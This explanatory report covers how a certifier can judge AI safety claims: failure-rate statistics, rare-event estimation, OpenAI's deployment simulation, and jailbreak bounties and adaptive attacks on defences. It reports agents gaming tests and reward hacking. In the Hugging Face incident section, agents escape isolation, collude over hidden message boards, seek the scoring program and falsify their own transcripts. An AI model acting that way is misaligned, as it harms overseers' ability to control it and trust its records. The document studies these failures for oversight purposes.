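The saving is therefore only as good as the grounds for that belief. Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian method but insist that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation. In one of their examples, engineers want to conclude from a thousand hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. They can do so only if they essentially believed it before testing.

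A maker's record gives only limited support for trusting a new version, though it is the most natural basis for doing so. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will succeed again at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successful versions of the assistant would give 11/12, or 92%. But a version would count as a success only if it failed no more than once in a million conversations, and showing that takes about three million clean logs for each version. The new version also has to resemble the old ones in whatever matters for safety, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between programs. A model retrained on new data might differ from its predecessor in unintended ways.

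Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a good record followed by a long clean test justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. They were considering requirements such as one failure in a billion hours. For a requirement of one failure in 100,000 conversations, cutting the sample by two-thirds could save a certifier years of reading, provided she has not counted the same evidence twice. If her 90% came from the maker's report of its own clean logs, for example, she cannot also count those logs as part of the sample.

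### Reaching rarer failures with fewer samples

A log records one answer to each question. Language models generate text partly at random, so a question that got a safe answer in the log might get a dangerous one if asked again. A certifier who can run the model can ask each question many times, or calculate the probability of a particular answer, and so detect risks that the log does not show.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a method for predicting failures that have not yet occurred. They call a query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Most of the danger usually lies in the few queries where this probability is highest, and a larger set of queries is likely to include worse ones. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, therefore tried to predict how the worst query in a large set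 would compare with the worst in a small one.

Jones's team converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory implies that, under fairly general conditions, the highest scores in a large sample follow one of three patterns. In the one the team expected, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. From 1,000 queries, for example, they can estimate how dangerous the worst of 100,000 will be.

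To check the forecasts, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all intended to extract instructions for making it. They predicted the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from as few as 100, using two Claude models and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten.

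The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that ten scores are few and that an unlucky test set can mislead. They also assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and that attackers do not adapt to the answers they receive. Most of their experiments measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, which takes less work than judging whole answers but only approximates the harm. For the medicines assistant, the method could show that 10,000 apparently safe questions included some with a worrying chance of a bad answer, but it is not accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000 from 5 in 100,000.

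Other researchers use importance sampling, or reweighting, to estimate the probability of a rare answer to a single question. They make the answer more common, then correct for the change. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a question once in a million attempts. A researcher alters the model so that every version of that answer becomes 100,000 times as likely, and counts each one she sees as 1/100,000 of a failure. In 1,000 attempts she will see about 100, which together count as 1/1,000 of a failure. Dividing by the 1,000 attempts gives an estimate of one in a million. Direct sampling would need millions of attempts for a comparable result.

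In practice, altering a model does not raise the probability of every dangerous answer equally. If the altered model rarely produces one form of the failure that the original produces more often, the researcher will usually miss that form and underestimate the failure's probability. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to prevent this by adjusting the model's weights gradually and limiting the adjustment when a few samples begin to dominate the estimate. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. In the easiest setting to verify, where the events were appearances of particular tokens, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for probabilities below one in ten million, even counting the computation used to adjust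 the model.

Those tests used two small models, of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates took so many samples. The method also requires the model's weights, which makers of commercial systems rarely share. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies reweighting to harmful answers, so it also depends on an automated judge of what is harmful. According to Yang and colleagues, a method of this kind needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling when about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates another form of reweighting on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. It estimates how often the stories were very hard to read or had unusual probabilities, not how often they were unsafe. When Yang and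 colleagues tried that approach on events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it found none.

Splitting leaves the model unchanged and draws more samples from answers that have begun to go wrong. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 takes a worrying turn halfway through, and 1 in 1,000 of those ends dangerously, for an overall probability of one in a million. A researcher starts 10,000 answers and expects 10 to take the worrying turn. She copies each of these 1,000 times and lets the model finish the copies, which gives about 10 dangerous endings. Each copy counts as one ten-millionth of the original sample, so the estimate is about one in a million. The model generates 20,000 half-answers in total.

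Liu, Didier and colleagues prove in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) that estimates from a method of this type are right on average however the researcher groups the unfinished answers, though a poor choice of groups makes single estimates more erratic. They use the model's internal activity to judge which answers look promising, which requires white-box access. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models. Like the reweighting methods, theirs holds the question fixed, whereas the maker's claim concerns a million different conversations a day. Dorman and colleagues suggest combining precise estimates for a few questions with the kind of extrapolation that Jones's team developed, but the errors of both methods would then affect the result.

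Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, let the input vary and estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's first choice. They did this by splitting samples of the model's internal activity instead of its text. They tested the method only on models of one, two and four layers, at probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their estimates depend on how well a fitted curve describes the model's usual activity. An older method that tended to overestimate the risk did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, while their own method often did better when they penalised both errors about equally. A certifier would usually prefer an overestimate, since an underestimate could lead her to approve an unsafe system.

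### Tasks that take several steps

Some dangers arise only if an AI agent completes a series of steps. To copy itself onto a rented computer, for instance, it might have to open an account, obtain money, rent the machine and install the software. Agents rarely complete the whole series, so testers divide the task into milestones, prepare the situation an agent would face at the start of each, and let it try each milestone separately. If it fails every time, they have a clean record for the whole task.

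Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that the value of a clean record depends on what the agent loses when it fails. They used results published in 2024 for two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra. Each model had failed all ten unguided attempts at each of four milestones in a task that involved implementing a research paper. They asked how many attempts a similar agent could make in the real world before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%.

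At 97.5% confidence, we allow a 1 in 40 chance that the agent failed all 40 attempts by luck. If it had the same chance p of passing each milestone, it would fail every attempt with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰, which equals 1/40 when p = 8.8%. The chance at one milestone could be higher, but then the others would have to be lower. The chance of passing all four in a row is greatest when the four chances are equal, which makes it 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

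If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it can finish only by passing all four milestones in a row. Counting each try at a milestone as one attempt, such a run can start at B − 3 places in B attempts. The chance of completion is therefore at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues extend this to 185 attempts with the help of a computer search.

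If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes, however many failures come between them. From the same 40 failed tests, a certifier can then certify a completion risk of at most 1% for only 10 attempts. An agent with an 8.8% chance at each milestone would have a risk of about 0.8% after 10 attempts and 1.2% after 11. By 169 attempts it would almost certainly have finished. Many agents do keep some progress, since a rented computer or a saved file remains after a failed step. A certifier who assumed that every failure erased all progress could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

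Whether failures reset an agent's progress matters more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a certifier wants to show that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task in a million attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that she would need about 1,200 failed tests if every failure resets progress, and about 16 million if none does. If the agent saves its progress at only some milestones, the number falls between the two and depends mostly on the longest stretch without a save.

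All these figures rely on the assumption that the agent succeeds no more often in deployment than in the tests, whatever has happened earlier in the attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the tests do not check it. It could fail if testers prepare harder situations than the agent would create for itself, if the agent gets better at a milestone by learning from failed attempts, or if it finds a route that skips a milestone. The paper cites work by Højmark and colleagues in which estimates from separate milestones understated how often agents completed whole tasks.

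Even accurate average success rates for each step can give the wrong rate for the whole task if the steps share a hidden cause. Suppose a task has two milestones, and the agent passes both on the 5% of networks that have a certain security flaw and neither on the rest. Testers who try each milestone on fresh networks will measure a 5% success rate for each, and if they multiply the two, they will conclude that the agent completes the task 0.25% of the time. It actually does so 5% of the time, because it passes the second milestone on every network where it passes the first.

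## What studies of real interaction logs have found

The calculations so far have taken the logs as given. Before a conversation can count towards a finding, someone has to record it, decide whether it is eligible, sample it and grade it, and someone else should check the grader's work. A mistake or a convenient choice at any of these stages can change the result, even if the later calculations are correct.

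The largest published example is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations involved four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI built the models, kept the records, drew the sample and supplied the grader, so readers have to trust the company at every stage.

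### From a conversation to a finding

The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, requests sent by other companies' software, and work done with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For technical reasons, they also excluded every conversation with an attached file. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates best represent the remaining traffic. These exclusions have ordinary explanations, but any of them could shift a failure rate. For example, if the maker of the medicines assistant excluded attachments, the sample would omit every conversation in which a patient sent a photo of a prescription.

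The team drew individual user messages at random from the eligible traffic and examined the answer to each. Their rates are therefore per answer, whereas the medicines assistant's maker makes a claim about conversations. If a typical conversation with the assistant contains five answers and dangerous answers occur independently, a rate of 1 in 100,000 answers means that about 5 in 100,000 conversations contain a dangerous answer, which is five times the claimed limit.

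The grader was another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, with separate instructions for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate speech, help with violent crime or encouragement of a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or misreporting a tool's output. OpenAI validated its graders for earlier safety reports, but the study gives no figure for how many failures they miss.

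The main check by Williams and colleagues compares forecasts made before a model's release with rates observed afterwards. The same graders produce both numbers, so the check cannot reveal failures they miss both times. If a grader overlooks half of all failures before and after release, the forecast will match the observed rate, but the true rate will be twice as high. Several categories also depend on the model's written reasoning. For example, an answer counts as a fabricated fact only if that reasoning indicates that the model was presenting something untrue as true. If a later model wrote down less of its reasoning, the count could fall even if the model were no more honest.

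### Forecasting a model's behaviour before release

Before a new version is released, a certifier has no real interactions with it to examine. Williams and colleagues address this with a method they call deployment simulation. They take a real conversation with the previous model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next answer. An automated audit searches these new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the familiar kinds. The resulting rates serve as forecasts, which the team checks after release by running the same graders on real traffic.

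In 13 cases, the rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%). "Challenging Prompts", an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, did so in 7 (54%).

Three of the hard prompts' six misses involved extremist content. For that content, the hard prompts produced a rate of 0.0% for every model, so they predicted no change, which the team counted as a miss. Excluding extremism, deployment simulation was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the hard prompts in 7. Across all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate barely moved, deployment simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16. Its lead is smaller in both cases than in the headline figures. Extremist answers were so rare that the predictions about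 them are based on only a handful of cases.

The method also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 pairs of a model and a type of misbehaviour, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some types of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, so a forecaster who knew only that models misstate their work far more often than they praise terrorists would also achieve a high correlation. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

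In a harder test, which the team registered in advance for GPT-5.4, deployment simulation failed to beat the assumption that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Its forecasts were better than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, under a score that penalises a forecast more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the observed number of failures. Chance alone would produce a result at least as good about two times in three (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues note that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a forecast of no change. Where rates did change by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of 11 categories.

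A few categories show how uneven the forecasts were. All rates are per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum but presents this as a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have been off by a factor of about 3. If a forecast for the medicines assistant were too low by as much as this one, a certifier could expect 17 dangerous answers in a day of a million answers when there would be 352.

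The team traced most of its largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. They showed this by having GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations again, so that the user requests were identical. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause, but checking whether the fix worked will require forecasts for later models.

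OpenAI registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered a revised set on 20 April, after the release. According to the study, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The team then found two mistakes in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured its method. Correcting them weakened the evidence that the simulation beat the hard prompts, from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047, and the team no longer treats that result as confirmatory. It published all three versions of the analysis, so readers can see the effect of the corrections.

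Williams and colleagues also tested whether the method could find misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for. They showed in retrospect that the automated audit would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. However, this was only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. For GPT-5.4, they found no new type of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations, and they conclude that none occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000 answers. This conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a type that appears at least ten times in the sample, and a single retrospective success is weak evidence for that assumption.

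Under a single model, the rates also varied over the weeks, often by more than they typically changed from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain part of the variation. The GPT-5.4 figures come from two weeks in March, so a certifier could not assume that they would hold in September.

Models rarely mistake real conversations for tests, which is an advantage because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each of six groups of conventional tests.

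Agents are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model that acts on live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model, the judge, was asked to pick the real session over the simulated one. The judge chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the second model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past responses. Without that information, the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

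### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside certifiers seldom have a company's private logs, but they can replay public ones. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, donated by people in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write new responses to 100,000 of these conversations, then used the responses to forecast how often each model would misbehave. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private logs. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

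*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but far too imprecise to decide whether a system meets a limit of 1 in 100,000. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as misreporting what a tool did. WildChat contains few conversations of this kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

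Outsiders also rarely see a model's written reasoning. When this reasoning was hidden from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll then used an OpenAI model to grade 15 models from four companies, including their own. They acknowledge that the grader may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second grader produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so the agreement does little to rule out bias. An independent certifier would need to repeat the comparison with graders from several companies, or with people, and would need private logs to find out how far to trust the public ones. OpenAI could calculate the accuracy figures for WildChat only by comparing the forecasts with its own records, and the figures may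 not apply to other companies' models.

### What a conversation does not show

Even a complete archive contains only what people have already typed, so a new way to make the medicines assistant recommend an overdose will not appear in any log until somebody uses it. Replaying old conversations with a new model will not reveal it either. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that models with new abilities may create risks that older conversations would never bring out. OpenAI describes deployment simulation as a complement to adversarial testing, and does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

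Some harm does not show up in the conversation. Suppose a parent asks for the usual dose of a painkiller without mentioning that the patient is two years old, and the assistant gives the correct dose for an adult. A grader would probably pass the answer. If the child falls ill, the evidence will be in a hospital's records. Someone planning a crime might spread questions over several accounts so that each log looks harmless. To detect such cases, a certifier needs information from outside the logs, such as reports to poison centres or links between accounts.

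The system may also act through channels that nobody thought to record, or alter the record. Both were unlikely for a chatbot that only answered questions, but they became practical problems for investigators in the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and adds that the models were running under reduced safeguards. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the records. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

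The logs contained evidence of a collective effort that the agents' test scores would not have shown. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for a way to pass anyway. An automated review of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 were trying to get information about the scoring program or access to it, although METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. METR searched all the transcripts and found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none that had done so.

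Because the agents influenced one another, a certifier could not treat their failures as independent. A sample from the week before they made contact would have given little warning of 700 agents attacking the same target.

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full written reasoning, read a copy of the main message board, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The team could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves, nor could they run the research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important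 to the report's conclusions. It also discloses that its wish not to deter companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and editing decisions.

The first transcripts OpenAI supplied gave a very incomplete picture. OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, which tends to turn up what investigators already suspect. On its second visit, METR took 15 random messages about the attack and tried to find the agents that had written them. Only three were in the set of about 285 transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and concluded that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

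For the third visit, OpenAI supplied almost every transcript that mentioned the message board. METR drew 100 random messages from the board and traced 93 of them to the exact action that had produced them. It linked another six to a likely author and could not trace the last one. METR concluded that it now had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. The missing activity was mostly in gaps within transcripts, some of which arose when the agents' working environments reset. Agents had also communicated in places that the copy of the message board did not cover, though METR believes these carried only a small share of the traffic.

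METR learned only on this third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, at least one entry showed something other than what the agent had done, apparently to deceive the program that would score it. All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious experiments. It looked for subtler ones and found none, but a sufficiently skilful falsification would be undetectable from the transcript alone. Agents could also have changed the message board, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, they had gained enough control over the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered it significantly.

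METR had to use AI graders because there was so much material, and the graders made many errors. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A search for falsified records missed at least one agent that METR knew had produced them. Graders also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's request to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that the request was deceptive, and a second grader then suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem. The grading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but was not confident of detecting a lie.

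METR did not find out why many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. It had agreed not to investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, but METR's investigation did not cover the records of that use either. The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

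### When a sample of logs counts as evidence

A certifier should draw the random sample herself, using a procedure she fixes before the maker knows which conversations she will take. If the maker excludes any traffic for privacy or technical reasons, she should find out how much and limit the certificate to the remaining traffic. Privacy need not prevent her from sampling, since she could read the conversations on the maker's premises with names removed.

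The certifier also has to establish that the archive is complete, and she can adapt METR's method of tracing messages to do this. Her testers could pose as patients, hold 300 conversations with the medicines assistant at random times, and later look for all of them in the archive. If none is missing, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such conversations have disappeared. Some testers should complain about a dangerous answer, because the maker might delete only embarrassing conversations. But this check detects only large gaps, since 1% of the assistant's traffic is 10,000 conversations a day and the maker's claim concerns 10.

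Records that expose any later change offer stronger protection. In one common design, each entry carries a short code computed from its own contents and the previous entry's code. Anyone who alters or removes an old entry has to recompute every later code. If the maker sends the latest code to the certifier every hour, the certifier can detect the change by comparing the archive with the codes already received. This would not have caught the agents in the Hugging Face case, because their false information entered the transcripts during recording. To prevent that, the recording software has to run where the system under examination cannot reach it. In October 2026 METR recommended treating the tools that record AI systems' behaviour as critical to security, because some systems have begun to cover up evidence.

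Rereading some of the conversations the grader passed is not enough to measure how often it misses dangerous answers. If pharmacists reread 1,000 passed conversations and find no dangerous answers, up to 3 in 1,000 of all those it passed could still contain one, which is 300 times the rate the maker claims. The certifier can learn more by testing the grader on known dangerous answers, particularly if she mixes them in with the real logs. She should also avoid using the system under examination, or a closely related one, as the grader.

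Finally, the logs have to come from the version the certifier is assessing. Deployment simulation can provide a forecast for an unreleased version, but one such forecast was off by a factor of 21. With an error that large, the true rate could be about 1 in 5,000 when the forecast is 1 in 100,000. She could ask the maker to file the forecast with her before release, and grant a certificate for a few weeks at most, until she has graded a sample of the new version's real conversations.

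## Adversarial testing and what a failed attack shows

Suppose the medicines assistant always gives a dangerous answer about one pair of drugs, and patients ask about that pair in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, or ten times a day. A random sample of 10,000 logs has only about a 10% chance of including one of these conversations. An examiner who works through a list of 500 pairs known to be dangerous will find the fault if, and only if, the pair is on her list. Direct examination can therefore find faults that a sample of logs would probably miss, but it covers only what examiners think of, whereas logs cover whatever users do.

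The maker's rate claim allows ten dangerous answers a day, so it is still true if the assistant makes no other dangerous mistakes. Yet the assistant endangers every patient who asks about that pair. A certifier who checks only the rate might never learn of this fault, which the maker could repair in an hour.

The examiner can lengthen her list. If the assistant covers 1,500 medicines, there are about 1.1 million pairs, roughly as many as the conversations in one day, and a program could ask about all of them. However, there are about 561 million combinations of three medicines, and the danger may also depend on the patient's age or on how the question is worded. She may also have to repeat each question. If the assistant gives the dangerous answer only 1 time in 10, she has to ask 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing it. Like a grader, she will also miss any interaction that isn't in her reference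 books.

Attackers search for inputs that make the system fail, including ones patients would rarely type. A certifier who wants to assess a claim that the system resists attack therefore needs testers who search the same way.

### Planning an engagement

Security testers call one commissioned round of testing an engagement. The certifier should settle the terms of an engagement before it starts, because each term affects what the result means. The following plan could test the claim that a person without technical training, given one working day, cannot get the assistant to recommend an overdose.

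| Decision | Plan for the medicines assistant |
|---|---|
| Threat model: who attacks, and for what | A member of the public who wants the assistant to recommend a dose above the licensed maximum |
| Attackers' skill and time | 60 people without technical training, one working day each |
| Access | The ordinary chat window, with no information about the filters |
| Safeguards | All switched on, as patients meet them |
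| Success criterion | One recommendation above the maximum, confirmed by two pharmacists |
| Stopping rule | Everyone completes the day, whatever the others have found |
| Retest after repair | The successful attacks, variations on them, and a fresh round with new people |

The threat model should determine what counts as a successful attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic tested filters meant to stop a non-expert from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team reasoned that such a person would need detailed and reliable answers to most of his questions, since he could not check them himself. It therefore looked for a "universal jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject. Participants had to obtain answers to ten forbidden questions,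 each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and could earn up to $15,000.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the goal was a jailbreak that worked on all the questions, because one that worked on only some would also have revealed a worrying gap. Anthropic later held a public demonstration in which 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats and four teams passed all the levels, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Only one team used a universal jailbreak, while another used a borderline case and two used several separate jailbreaks. A certifier could therefore report one success or four, depending on the criterion. Sharma's team had a reason to prefer the stricter criterion for weapons, which take many steps to build, but that reason doesn't apply to the medicines assistant, where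 a single overdose is enough to cause harm.

Attackers' access includes what they know about the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested one published defence for AI agents with an automated attack. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details of the published design. A certifier who tests only with uninformed attackers assumes that the design will stay secret.

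Whether testers should leave the safeguards on depends on the claim being tested. Switching them off shows what the model could do if they failed, but a claim about the product requires a test of the whole product. In Anthropic's bounty, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the team traced the success to an error in the surrounding software that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a filter flagged an answer. A test of the filter alone would have missed this error. The bounty also tested a prototype that refused far more requests than later versions, so the results do not transfer directly to those versions.

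Without a stopping rule, a maker could end the test as soon as the results looked good. Testers can stop at the first successful attack if the certifier only wants to know whether the claim is false, but they may then miss other faults. If she wants a list of repairs, the testers should use all their time.

Repeating the successful attacks after a repair is not enough, since the maker may have blocked only those exact attacks. *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes models trained in successive rounds against simulated attackers. Within three rounds, the attackers' success rate fell enough to meet the paper's standard for safety. But models trained against only one family of attacks still failed at least 10% of the time against other families.

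The researchers then trained models on several attack families at once and varied the share of harmless requests in the training data. They checked whether each model resisted direct attacks, answered harmless requests and withstood unfamiliar attack families. No mixture passed all three checks, and two of the three pairs of checks would have approved a model that was not robust. The paper proposes that developers declare which attack families they have trained a model against, so that a certifier could choose others for the retest.

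A new version of a model can also improve in one subject but not in others. In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, compared two versions of xAI's Grok. Attacks assembled with expert guidance included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, they included about as many universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 as before, or more.

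### What a clean result is worth

A single successful attack refutes a claim that an AI system resists attack. If every attack in a test fails, the result supports the claim only for the kind of people who tried and the effort they made.

Suppose all 60 testers of the medicines assistant fail. The zero-failure bound applies to people as well as conversations. If the 60 are a random sample of the people the claim describes, up to 5% of such people might still succeed within a day. If 100 of them try every day, five could succeed each day. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 would succeed, the certifier would need about 3,000 testers, all of whom fail.

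Few certifiers can recruit so many attackers, so it often makes sense to use stronger ones than the claim mentions. If ten specialists fail after two weeks each, a layperson with one day will probably fail too. This assumes that the specialists' methods include any method a layperson might find, which is likely but not certain.

Anthropic's first bounty was much larger. The company invited 405 people, and its research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports 183 active participants. Sharma's team estimated from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None found a universal jailbreak. Nobody got answers to more than six of the ten questions when the team counted only answers with about as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

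The failure of all 183 participants to find a universal jailbreak is good evidence that most people like them would fail too. It is weaker evidence that nobody like them could succeed. If 1 in 100 such people could find a universal jailbreak, there was still a 16% chance that the 183 would include none of them. If only 1 in 1,000 could, the chance was 83%. The participants also spent about 26 hours each on average, and 183 people working for 26 hours may never reach an attack that takes one person 100 hours to develop.

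Anthropic's later tests illustrate both problems. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four successive designs of the filters and reduced the number of questions to eight. They also recorded partial successes, which addresses part of Willison's objection. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

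| Filter design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| First redesign | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Second redesign | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The people who found the four universal jailbreaks against the previous generation reported that each took 27 hours on average. The one against the first redesign took 100 hours. No one found a universal jailbreak for the second redesign during the bounty, but Cunningham's team discloses in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A certificate based only on the bounty could have accurately described what its participants achieved and still misled a reader who was worried about experts.

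Cunningham and colleagues describe the production version as the most robust they tested. It withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of work and had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt. But that rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single high-risk vulnerability. If this version were no better than the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Even this calculation assumes attempts are independent, although each participant makes many related ones. The bounty's rules and questions also changed between designs, so the table is better evidence of a general improvement than of the exact ranking.

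Clean results are the weakest evidence of safety when the testers did not try very hard. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose automated ones. When Nasr's team adapted its attacks to each defence and used much more computing power, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one defence, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in every scenario they attempted. An automated search succeeded in 69% of a subset of these scenarios.

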